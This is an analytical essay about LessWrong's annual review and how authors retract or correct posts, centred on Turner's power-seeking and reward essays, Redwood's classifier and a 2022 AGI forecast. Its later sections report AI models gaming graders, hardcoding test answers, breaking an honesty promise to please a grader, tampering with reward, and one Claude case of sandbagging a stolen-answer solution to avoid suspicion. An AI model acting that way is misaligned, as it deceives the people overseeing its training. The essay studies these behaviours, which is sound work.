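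Oliver Habryka, a member of LessWrong's team, opened the review of posts from 2019 in December 2020 with *The LessWrong 2019 Review*. He asked authors to note where they disagreed with their critics and, if they had time, to update their posts in response. In a comment, another team member hoped for a more ambitious review that would list what was inadequate about the site's best posts, which authors would then fix before the posts went into a printed book. At least three people had substantially rewritten posts during the first review, a year earlier, but two of them worked for LessWrong.

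Some users didn't want authors to rewrite old posts. One argued that heavy editing loses the "aliveness" of a first attempt, and that a thoroughly rewritten post partly belongs to the year of the rewrite. A commenter on *Reviewing the Review* wanted authors to leave the old text alone and link to the improved version. That suits corrections because readers can compare the two texts, but people voting on the old page would still be judging the uncorrected text.

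A self-review takes less work than a rewrite. *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, by Raemon of LessWrong's team, asks reviewers to give voters information rather than a verdict. For example, naming a specific misunderstanding that a post causes is more useful than calling the post overrated. Authors are often well placed to do this because they get the confused replies.

Voters have to at least skim a post's reviews before they finalise their vote. Raemon complained that in earlier years the reviews then disappeared, so someone who followed a link to the post years later might never see a detailed critique. In December 2024, he announced that upvoted reviews would now appear beside spotlighted posts. Skimmers see only the beginning of each review unless they expand it, so he advised reviewers to put the most important information in the first sentence. An author who starts a self-review with what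 still holds up could easily hide the correction from skimmers.

Authors can publish a self-review as a separate post instead of a comment. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. He published his review of that post separately on 10 January 2021, the day before the final vote opened.

Self-reviews can also earn money. In the review of 2021 posts, the organisers generally paid $50 for a review that gave some reasons and $100 for a serious attempt to evaluate a post or add significant information. One $100 prize went to Logan Strohl, who writes about learning through close observation, partly for noticing that an original frame was "maybe 50% wrong". Strohl had not thought of the self-review as a review and was surprised to win. The following year, 31 of 227 reviews won prizes of $50 to $200.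 Six of the first ten winners listed in *First round of review prizes for this year* had reviewed their own posts. Three of the six won $200, and another, Lee Sharkey, won $100 for reviewing an early post on sparse autoencoders.

### How the votes add up

The published prices for votes of strength 1, 4 and 9 (1, 10 and 45 points) all fit a simple formula:

cost of a vote of strength n = n(n + 1)/2

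Each extra step therefore takes one point more than the step before it. Going from strength 8 to 9 takes nine points, enough to give nine other posts a vote of strength 1. The 500-point budget is enough to give 50 posts a vote of strength 4. One commenter on Raemon's announcement objected that the points required don't follow a quadratic formula, but this formula is quadratic.

If voters exceed their budget, the site scales down all their votes. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* thought the budget was too large, because only very active users would have read enough posts to use it all, which would give them more influence than everyone else.

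The organisers have changed who can vote and how much each vote counts several times. Only users with more than 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. Habryka opened voting in the second to anyone who had registered before 2019, but published a separate ranking for the 1,000-karma group and expected to give it about 70% of the attention. Later, votes from that group counted three times as much as other people's. Raemon disliked the sudden jump at 1,000 and thought karma was too messy a measure of judgement to give high-karma users much more power. He replaced the jump with a gradual scale.

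The site now multiplies votes by strong-vote power, so a voter with 1,000 karma has twice the influence of a voter with 100, down from three times under the old rule. A voter with 25,000 karma has more than three times the influence of a voter with 100.

### Turner's post on the ballot

Turner announced his rewritten power-seeking post in *2019 Review Rewrite* on 23 December 2020, nine days into the discussion period and 19 days before the final vote opened. He included his self-review, which he also posted as a comment under the original, and asked readers to comment there. Those he thanked for reading the new version or giving feedback included Vanessa Kosoy, who had helped catch his misreading of a theorem the year before, and Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 conjecture the theorems were meant to clarify.

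Voters could also read Wentworth's review, which praised the post but criticised its model of the world. Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts. Among the 61 with at least 1,000 karma, Turner's post tied for 18th place (listed as 18.5 in the results). Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could gradually lead to catastrophe, came first.

The page that people voted on contained the rewritten text, so the ballot didn't reward the false general claim from 2019. Some voters may still have relied on their memory of the earlier version, and the rank doesn't show how many approved of the changes. But as Habryka had hoped, the review gave Turner a reason to go back to a year-old post and replace an overstatement with a more careful claim, in time for readers to judge the result.

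The review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* did not expose the problem that later led Turner to disown the post. Turner was still excited about the work's implications, and Wentworth's main objection was about how the model divides up the world. Neither of them addressed whether a trained AI would adopt its reward function as a goal. Turner added his warning to the post more than two years after the vote. Each post gets only one review, so there was no second vote. Habryka had raised the possibility of a ten-year review in his 2020 announcement, but he wanted it to find good old posts rather than catch bad ones.

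Turner's later views reached the ballot as separate posts. His essay arguing that reward is not what trained networks aim for came fifth in the review of 2022 posts, according to LessWrong's results. The essay, which gives the reasoning behind his retraction, ranked higher than the post he retracted had, although the voters and the competing posts were different. His 2024 memo came up for review in the winter of 2025–26, and one reviewer called it "deeply confused".

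### Redwood's correction as a candidate

Redwood's follow-up about its injury classifier was also eligible for the review of 2022 posts and came 142nd of the 161 posts with a positive total. The original report isn't among those 161. It probably never reached the final vote, since only seven posts there failed to get a positive total. The follow-up did better than its rank suggests, because most posts written that year were never on the ballot.

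Habryka wrote in his review that the follow-up was great, mainly because Redwood had avoided "doubling down" on presenting its research in a positive light. He said the update had made him hopeful about a culture in which people who overstate something "can say 'oops', learn and move on". He also had the impression that Redwood had changed its approach considerably and had not made a similar error since.

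Other comments on the follow-up were technical. One reader gave GPT-3 the passage that had fooled Redwood's classifier, in which a character's eyes explode. GPT-3 also failed when asked simply whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. A team member replied that this was unsurprising, because Redwood had built the passage to fool one particular model, and that a fair test would attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how hard it was to find a failure.

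Habryka's praise is compatible with the low rank, because a post can be an excellent example of how to admit a mistake and still be less useful to researchers than a new method. Redwood's post on causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of what a neural network is doing, came 34th in the same vote.

### Second thoughts in the winter of 2025–26

The latest completed review covered posts from 2024, and several authors used it to report that their views had changed. One had advised people on how to prepare for AI that matches human abilities, with a median forecast of late 2027. The author now expected it in late 2029 but still recommended the same actions. They also checked their predictions for 2025 and found that they had overestimated public attention to AI and progress on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The correction is partial but unusually clear, because the author specified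 which forecast had changed and by how much. People who had planned their careers around the earlier date might disagree that the same advice still applies.

Another author argued in mid-2024 that there was good reason to doubt whether language models could reason in general ways. In a self-review 18 months later, they wrote that essentially all the specific evidence they had found most convincing "no longer held for frontier models four months later". The self-review is admirably direct, but the review of 2024 posts didn't open until about a year after the evidence had stopped holding. The delay gives excitement about posts time to fade, but in a field that moves this fast, it also leaves outdated claims uncorrected.

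A third author revised in the opposite direction. Their post had questioned whether everything a model represents corresponds to neat, separate features, an idea that had motivated much of the work on sparse autoencoders. After researchers became more sceptical of that idea, the author decided that the post had been right and should have been "a bit more confident".

The review also continues to prompt rewrites. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, reread his series on how people model their own minds and replaced "homunculus", a term that had bothered him since publication, with "Active Self" in six of the posts. He recorded this in a changelog, which answers part of the objection to silent rewrites.

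Most authors who reviewed their own work were happier with it. One wrote, "I think this post is very good (disclaimer: I am the author)." Self-reviews can easily become advertisements, especially since a post needs a review to reach the final vote. But one author, who had posted a call to take a community survey, recommended leaving that post out of the year's best, while maintaining that the survey had been worth doing.

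### Should a ballot reward importance or correctness?

LessWrong's instructions don't make it fully clear what a vote means. Voters on the 2019 ballot rated posts on a scale from "No" through "Neutral", "Good" and "Important" to "Crucial", and voters on the current one also judge how important a contribution was. But Habryka introduced the review as a check on which posts still held up, and asked reviewers whether each post was "epistemically sound". One commenter on his announcement wished everyone knew what votes were supposed to show, such as whether people should vote for posts they currently agree with.

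The disagreement peaked that winter over Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The post explains coherence theorems, which state roughly that an agent can be led to waste resources unless it chooses as if maximising some measure of value. One reviewer thought that critics had raised many unanswered objections to using these theorems to predict how advanced AI would behave, and that including the post in the collection would therefore be "quite misleading".

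Wentworth had defended the post in an earlier review, arguing that some resources are useful for almost any goal, so the way an agent trades them off against other things can reveal what it prefers overall. The critic found this reasonable but thought it was a different argument, which relied on economic incentives and didn't support Yudkowsky's more specific claims about how an AI would think.

Another user replied that a post can be significant even if it is wrong. They compared the post to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. They considered Searle's argument wrong and misleading, but would still list it among the important works in the philosophy of mind. The critic answered that Yudkowsky had written the post in 2017, and that a review of 2019 should reflect what people thought around that time. Someone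 else added that publishing a piece without a counterpoint suggests that readers should accept it as true. The post tied for 46th place among voters with at least 1,000 karma.

Whether voters judge posts on correctness or importance affects authors who want to correct themselves. If they vote for correctness, an author who reveals a serious flaw can expect to lose votes. If they vote for importance, an author should lose fewer votes by admitting a flaw, but a flawed post can win, and many readers will take a place among the best posts as an endorsement.

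In the review of 2024 posts, the top 50 included a post in which Max Harms argued that developers should train advanced AI only to be corrigible, meaning that it would help people to correct it. LessWrong's list of winners displays a short summary of each post. The summary for this one ends with a note that Harms is unsure the approach works and "later found serious flaws", so people who read only the list still see the correction.

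Few posts get criticism that prominent. The organisers extended the discussion phase that winter, and in *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* they asked for more in-depth reviews of the leading posts, "especially critical ones". 94 people wrote reviews. Announcing the results for LessWrong, RobertM said that at least one review by Zack Davis, the most disagreed-with reviewer, had influenced RobertM's own vote, "which not many reviews accomplished".

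Habryka was somewhat reassured that the results of the first two reviews had little to do with posts' karma, since a vote that matched karma would have added hardly any information. But the difference doesn't show that the ballot is good at finding mistakes, because it could have come from voters catching errors or from voters rewarding influence and usefulness.

Criticism clearly changed at least one vote. A reviewer disliked much of Belrose and Pope's essay against counting arguments, which Turner had quoted in his memo, but gave it "a very grudging +9" because they thought its central point was important. After reading a response from Byrnes, the reviewer cut the vote to +1.

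## Retractions and corrections that were later disputed

A retraction can itself be a mistake. In April 2022, a writer partly retracted a warning about AI within days of publishing it, and some readers now think the warning was right. Turner's 2023 notice relies on an essay that he nearly retracted in part and whose claims are still disputed.

### A call to raise the alarm

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) was online by 8 April. "Timelines" are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, will arrive. The author was reacting to a week of new papers, including Google's on its language model PaLM, and thought there was a more than 30% chance that "extremely dangerous levels of capability" were three to seven years away.

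The author had already softened this forecast. A commenter quoted an earlier version, which said that a "fast takeoff" was quite likely under way and that AGI was two to five years away. The author admitted misusing "fast takeoff", which usually refers to AI rapidly improving itself, and changed the title.

The author also urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA) to switch the movement's focus to persuading AI experts of the danger, with the goal of restricting computing power, and asked whether Holden Karnofsky was the person to raise the alarm. They dismissed the risk of crying wolf, arguing that the big changes would soon be obvious to everyone.

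Some critics disputed the forecast. One gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and cited a 2015 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Another commenter expected a new survey to bring that date forward, but the median in one published a few months later was still 2059. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, however, gave a version of AGI a 25% chance of arriving before April 2029, close to the author's figure. They expected a more demanding version about a decade later.

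The call to action drew stronger objections. A commenter who had spent time around EA leaders feared that the movement would use up its influence raising an alarm without a plan. Another expected governments to respond with hasty, badly targeted bans and to hand power to agencies outside the movement's control. A third complained that the author hadn't named any event that could show the prediction was wrong, which left "baseball fields worth of wiggle room".

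The author retracted the call on 10 April. In a notice at the top of the post, they called it "rash and ill-conceived" and said they had been trying to express exasperation. They now thought an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort the problem needed. They also doubted their main reason for an alarm, which was that AI built in the way they had described would quickly improve itself.

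The author did not retract the forecast. They wrote in the notice, "I stand by my claims on roughly-human AGI probability", and told the critic who had complained about vagueness that they still disagreed with the critic's probabilities. The "[RETRACTED]" label in the title is therefore broader than the retraction, and someone who sees only the label in a list of posts will probably assume that the author gave up the forecast too.

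### Was the warning right after all?

A year later, after ChatGPT gained plugins that let it use the internet, one commenter wrote that the alarm "seems to have been entirely warranted", even if the proposed plan wouldn't have helped. The author held a similar view after the retraction. Three years after the post, another commenter went further, writing that "the post was right, and the pushback was wrong" and that EA would plausibly be in a better position if it had started spending its influence on advocacy back then.

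This commenter also wrote that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but OpenAI released it more than seven months after, on 30 November 2022. The mistake makes the retraction look worse timed than it was, although seven months is still very short compared with the decades in the surveys.

Nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right, because the author gave dangerous systems only about a 30% chance, never defined "extremely dangerous", and chose a period that runs until April 2029. But AI has improved much faster than most of the critics expected, and the forecast looks much more reasonable now than it did to many readers in 2022.

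Rapid progress doesn't settle whether EA leaders should have raised the alarm. An early campaign might have shaped the debate before ChatGPT brought millions of people into it, but it might also have wasted the movement's credibility on demands nobody had worked out, as the critics feared. The later commenters give no evidence about which would have happened, so the author's reasons for withdrawing the call still seem good.

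### The bet offered in reply

The commenter who sided with the post also pointed out that people who disagreed with it had "lost their bets". The day before the retraction, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, had offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would meet no more than one of seven conditions by a deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Matthew Barnett later reviewed the conditions and thought he had chosen most of them badly:

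| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | Guessing gets 25%, and scores were already rising fast |
| A training run that uses more than 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | Easily met if growth in computing continued for another 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
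| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Wrong code could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at about human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover far more than that in a lifetime |

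Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. After scores on MATH jumped later in 2022, Barnett put his chances of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners reported that both had paid.

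They would almost certainly have lost the bet anyway, since meeting any two of its conditions was enough to decide it. Models won gold at the 2025 olympiad, as *Hurtling through 2026* mentions, though none solved problem 6. A commenter looking back at the bet counted all the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met and only the two "real world" ones as unmet.

The loss is still weak evidence for the original forecast, because the bet was about a different question. At 3:1 odds, Helm-Burger needed to be at least 75% confident that AI would meet two of the conditions by 2030. As one commenter pointed out, someone who accepted the post's 30% chance of dangerous AI could reasonably have declined those odds. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but he took it because he needed only a better than one in four chance of winning to come out ahead on average.

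Few people accepted the bet, but that wasn't good evidence against short timelines. Several commenters objected that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout.

Barnett partly changed his mind. His median date for AI radically transforming human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. When a commenter urged him to accept the post's estimate of three to seven years, he replied that software could become very impressive long before it changed the human condition, because regulation or war might cause delays. He and the post's author disagreed partly about how quickly AI would improve, and he lost on that point. They also disagreed about how much the improvement would matter, which none of the seven conditions measured.

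### The essay behind Turner's notice

In his 2023 notice, Turner recommended his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) to correct the misleading picture in his power-seeking post. In the essay, he imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may work out what the button does, but its training has not reinforced thoughts about the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it.

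Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably preferred getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He argued that reinforcement learning would probably not produce agents whose main goal was reward, though agents might still want it less strongly.

Turner has corrected this essay too. In November 2022 he edited a claim about how reward reinforces earlier computations, because it was not true of all the methods he was discussing. In September 2023, four months after recommending the essay in the notice, he added that it covers model-free policy gradient methods, in which an agent learns how to act without building a model of its world. One critic has since called the essay harmful, arguing that its claims apply only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that readers come away with a "grossly inflated" idea of what it established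 even though Turner concedes the limits.

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether "reward hacking" by language models had proved him wrong. Models often did this, for example by writing a test's expected answers into their code instead of solving the problem. Turner drafted a post admitting that some of his essay's predictions had failed, but then decided that the essay had never been about this behaviour.

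He explained why in a new essay in December 2025. "Reward hacking" can mean finding an unintended way to complete a task, which he calls specification gaming, or trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thought that models were almost entirely doing the first, while his 2022 essay had been about the second. As evidence that he wasn't making this distinction only in hindsight, he pointed to an old argument with John Wentworth about specification gaming, in which he hadn't cited his essay on reward even though he was well known for citing it.

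Turner also cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered, but weaker evidence about its motives, since a model could choose its actions to get reward and still leave the reward function alone. Turner acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on that possibility. He added that a model's written reasoning can't resolve the question, because a phrase like "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well".

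He did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models already know, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

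This makes the 2022 essay less reassuring about current models. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, for two further reasons. Models may have learned to act out the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward. It has also proved easier than he expected to give a model any chosen priority, which could include reward.

### Turner's predictions and the 2026 study

Turner still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. For a published result to prove him wrong, it would have to meet three conditions:

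1. Given a clear choice, the system takes reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
2. This comes from standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward and no training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

His other prediction, about the cause, would fail only if such a result appeared along with good evidence that the model wasn't just imitating what it had read about AI. For instance, researchers might get the same result from a model trained without any text about AI.

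Seven months later, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which is close to what Turner had said nobody could measure. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.

The team made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Both copies then did the same tasks. If a copy had learned only about the grader, it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing, so the researchers had to set the two against each other. They measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

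gap = logit(rate in copy 1) − logit(rate in copy 2), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here "rate" is how often a copy does what the grader prefers in the first set of documents, so a positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. When it read the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change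 in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 in the late version and by about two in the earlier one.

Before reading the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. This suggests it may already have expected graders to reward finishing. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Results changed relatively little in comparisons that left out the grader.

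These results do not meet Turner's criteria. Neither test offers reward without task completion, because a model still completes the task when it breaks its promise or writes code in the style the grader rewards. The 87% is above his 70% threshold, but it measures a different choice in a single environment. Doing what a grader rewards is also different from tampering with its scores or deceiving it. The invented documents are less of a problem for his second condition, because they described what graders reward and gave no examples of models acting on it.

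Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic that comes closer to his third condition. A Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was trying to mislead whoever judged its work, but one incident doesn't show a reliable preference across many tasks.

Turner's criteria are narrower than his own account of reward optimization. In the December essay, he included models that choose actions because those actions maximise reward, even if the models don't tamper with anything. Such a model would contradict his view of what training produces, but it wouldn't meet the third condition, so it wouldn't count against his prediction. The new study therefore challenges his view more than the criteria suggest.

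The results are not decisive, partly because the researchers also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases its grader only as a means to some other goal. Turner's claim was about models that value reward for its own sake. The results also come mainly from coding tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side.

People who study these models closely still disagree about how to describe them. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus seemed to be obeying an "overpowering urge" rather than trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. One of the study's authors replied by citing its results and wondered what would convince the sceptic. The results are evidence against a simple urge, because such an urge should not reverse direction when only the model's beliefs about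 its grader and users change. They don't show whether the model cares about reward or has learned a flexible habit of working out what graders want.

Turner's retraction of his power-seeking post would mostly stand even if models do come to pursue their graders' approval. Such models would weaken his point that reward functions are not goals, but not his other objections to relying on the theorems.

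### What to ask of a retraction

Readers can't tell from the label "retracted" which claims the author has given up. In the fire alarm post, the label applied to the recommendation but not the forecast. Turner withdrew an argument in 2025 but kept the conclusion it supported, so anyone who relied on that conclusion now has to judge it on the remaining reasons.

Little new evidence about AI can have arrived in the two days or so before the fire alarm post's author retracted the call, but the post had drawn criticism, much of it sound, for the lack of a plan. That criticism was a good reason to drop the call but not the forecast, so the author was right to retract only the call. Turner had years of new evidence about language models, and changed the part of his case that it most clearly undermined.

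Social pressure is harder to assess. The fire alarm post's author pasted the same retraction notice under at least seven comments, apologised to everyone and suggested that readers trust the author's opinions less in future. One critic had written that the post's upvotes lowered their opinion of LessWrong's readers. The retraction may have been sincere and correct, but readers who followed the author's advice would have discounted someone whose expectations about AI progress proved more accurate than those of many critics. Turner had reasons both to give in and to hold out, because he faced repeated questions that assumed he had been wrong but also had a reputation tied to the essay. Readers can check his defence against the 2022 text, where he defines a reward optimizer near the top and acknowledges that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language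 model.

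## How readers voted on corrections and judged their authors

The fire alarm post's author advised readers to trust them less after the retraction. Other authors may fear a similar loss of trust, so some may keep their doubts to themselves. Votes and comments give some evidence about whether that fear is justified, but they don't show when readers quietly lower their opinion of an author.

### Originals and corrections side by side

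LessWrong's archive ranks posts by karma, so anyone can compare a correction with the post it corrects, provided each has its own page.

| Original | Karma and comments | Correction | Karma and comments | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's power-seeking post, 5 December 2019 | 162 karma, 39 comments | Clarification, 20 December 2019 | 42 karma, 8 comments | Original: 21 December 2024. Clarification: 4 June 2025 |
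| The same post | 162 karma | Notice, 16 May 2023 | No votes of its own | 7 October 2025 |
| The same post | 162 karma | Memo, 5 March 2024 | At most 267 karma | Original: 7 October 2025. Memo: 14 June 2026 |
| Redwood's first report, 5 May 2022 | 142 karma, at least 15 comments | Follow-up, 17 September 2022 | 143 karma, 12 comments | 14 November 2025 (comments on the first report: January 2025) |

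Turner's clarification got about a quarter as much karma as the post it corrected, according to the first two pages of LessWrong's list for December 2019. Redwood's follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, scored one point higher than the original report. Specialists on the AI Alignment Forum liked the original slightly more. In January 2025, the forum's *Adversarial Training* page, which counts only that forum's votes, showed 65 points for the original and 57 for the follow-up.

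The figure for Turner's memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, is an upper limit. The memo is not among the top 50 posts on LessWrong's list for 2024, the last of which had 267 karma. It probably had at least 125, because it appears in LessWrong's podcast of popular posts, which covers every post with that much karma, though the podcast also includes any post that moderators curate.

The other cases don't allow a fair comparison. The fire alarm post's author put the retraction on the same page as the warning, so one vote total covers both. Karnofsky published his 2016 reversal on a blog and in a Google document, where LessWrong users could not vote on it. DeepMind's *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* revised a whole research programme, so there is no single original to compare it with.

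Turner's *2019 Review Rewrite* has its own page, but he used it to announce changes to the original post and directed comments to the original. Some of the original's 39 comments may therefore be about the corrected text, and a low comment count on the announcement would not show a lack of interest.

### What a single total hides

The 162 points on Turner's post come from votes on at least three versions of it. Some people voted on the 2019 version, which contained the false general claim, and others on the version he rewrote for the annual review. Since May 2023, voters have seen the rewritten version below a warning that it is practically irrelevant to alignment. A strong upvote from 2019 still counts in full unless the voter changes it.

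The total has also stopped changing much. LessWrong's list for 2019 showed it at 162 in both December 2024 and October 2025, while the posts ranked nearest to it in December lost between one and four points. Perhaps few people voted on the post in those months, or upvotes and downvotes cancelled out.

Comments get far fewer votes than posts, which puts corrections made in comments at a disadvantage. For example, LessWrong lists seven posts and five comments that link to *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The posts have between 15 and 199 points, and the comments have between 1 and 9. Habryka's admiring review of Redwood's follow-up had 10 points, which is good for a comment but would be poor for a post. Turner's concession to Ngo has no separate score, because he inserted it into a comment he had written years before.

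### Allowing for karma inflation

Scores from different years are not directly comparable. A post needed 149 karma to make the top 50 of 2019, but 261 (75% more) for 2022 and 267 for 2024. The site had grown, and long-standing users' votes had become more powerful as they earned karma themselves. Some of the rise may also be due to a larger number of posts, which makes 50th place harder to reach. But posts from 2019 have had longer to collect votes, which makes the measured difference smaller.

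Ranking posts within the month they appeared avoids most of this problem. Turner's pair is the simplest example because he published both posts in December 2019. Among at least 100 posts that month, the original ranks 4th and the clarification about 51st, with 26% of the original's karma.

That looks like a poor result, but follow-ups often get fewer votes than the popular posts they continue, even when they correct nothing. Other authors published several that month:

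| First post | Karma | Follow-up | Karma | Follow-up's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moloch Hasn't Won* | 186 | *Perfect Competition* | 54 | 29% |
| *Moloch Hasn't Won* | 186 | *Imperfect Competition* | 73 | 39% |
| *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* | 150 | *Inductive biases stick around* | 64 | 43% |
| *Understanding Machine Learning (I)* | 44 | *Understanding Machine Learning (II)* | 24 | 55% |

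Turner's 26% is slightly lower than all of these. His clarification was a technical note that takes about three minutes to read, while the original takes 17. A drop was also likely because people mainly notice corrections to unusually popular posts, and whatever an author writes after such a post will probably do worse. The figures give little reason to think that readers punished or rewarded Turner for admitting a mistake.

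Redwood's follow-up did far better than a typical sequel. Vote inflation can't explain much of this, because the two posts appeared only four months apart. More likely, the follow-up was worth reading on its own, though this is a guess based on only two pairs of posts. It contained new experiments, an explanation of what had gone wrong and advice for anyone attempting something similar, whereas Turner's clarification was useful mainly to people who already knew the theorem.

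### The essay that outscored the post

In the notice on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner recommends *Reward is not the optimization target* over his other alignment posts. Voters seem to agree with him. The essay had 341 points in late 2023. By April 2025 it had 375, 2.3 times the power-seeking post's score, and ranked 18th on LessWrong's list for 2022.

Inflation accounts for much of the gap. Dividing each score by the 50th-place score for its year gives:

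- Essay on reward: 375 ÷ 261 = 1.44
- Power-seeking post: 162 ÷ 149 = 1.09

On this measure, the essay is ahead by about a third.

Even the adjusted figures don't show that readers preferred the correction to the original. Turner wrote the essay to argue for a general claim about reinforcement learning, and published it almost ten months before he added the notice. Readers could have upvoted it without having heard of the power-seeking theorems, or while still believing they matter. The notice may also have raised the essay's score by sending readers to it.

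The memo, in which Turner explicitly dismissed his theorems, did worse relative to its year than the power-seeking post. The memo may have more karma, but it missed the top 50 of 2024, while the post ranked 37th for 2019. With the same adjustment, the memo scores at most 1.

A post in which an author admits a change of mind can still be popular. Turner's retrospective on his PhD, in which he regretted spending so long on power-seeking, ranked 30th for 2022 and had 334 points and 66 comments in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, revised them in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which ranked 38th with 293 points. Both were among the site's most popular posts of the year, so they are weak evidence of how readers receive a typical revision.

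### What readers said to authors

When the fire alarm post's author announced the retraction in the comments, one reader replied, "Positive reinforcement for being able to do a retraction!" and added that retracting can be hard even when it is right. This was kind, and probably makes other people more willing to admit mistakes. But the reader praised the retraction without discussing which parts of the post were wrong. If authors can expect thanks for any retraction, they have a small incentive to concede to critics even when the critics are mistaken. This author resisted that incentive and stood by the forecast.

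Redwood also got a friendly response. No one in the 12 comments under the follow-up criticised the team for overselling its results. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had taken one of Barnett's bets earlier that year, thought the new post might be "too unfair" to what Redwood had accomplished. He had understood the classifier as a step towards a model that would choose not to write violent sentences. He still considered that a reasonable goal, and wrote that an unfinished task had not necessarily failed.

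Another reader asked why Redwood was ending the project when it had so many ideas for fixing it. The post's author, a team member, answered that making the changes would basically mean starting again, and that they could learn faster from simpler tasks. The sharpest criticism was about Redwood's choice of project, so an honest follow-up could not have answered it. One critic called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of failed attempts by other researchers to defend models against adversarial examples.

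Reactions to Turner's memo were more divided. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* called it the best explanation on LessWrong of its main point and thanked Turner for "the public service of writing it up". A second commenter agreed that the kind of training Turner described probably wouldn't produce a scheming AI, but put the chance that it would at about 5%, which they called "hardly hugely reassuring".

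Vanessa Kosoy, who had helped Turner find his misreading of a theorem in 2019, wrote the review that called the memo "deeply confused". Kosoy argued that Bostrom had been describing an AI that keeps learning while in use and pursues long-term results, so Turner's points about current language models did not refute him. Nor was Kosoy much reassured that training often fails to produce an agent that maximises reward, because if an AI would be dangerous even when training worked perfectly, imperfections in training are unlikely to make it safe. Kosoy compared Turner's reasoning to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations of its orbit leave out some errors. Another reader considered this review and still thought the memo valuable.

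Kosoy criticised Turner's current view and did not blame him for having once believed something else. Any count of praise and blame needs to separate the two. Turner used the memo both to withdraw his own claims and to attack other people's, and the attacks drew most of the argument. An author who only withdraws a claim gives critics much less to object to.

Readers can also admire an author's honesty while lowering their opinion of the author's competence. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, for example, the institute's leaders, rather than Karnofsky, admitted mistakes. Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts recommend, consulting people who had solved it before and following their advice. He was tempted to say that the institute had previously "tested every method except the method of trying".

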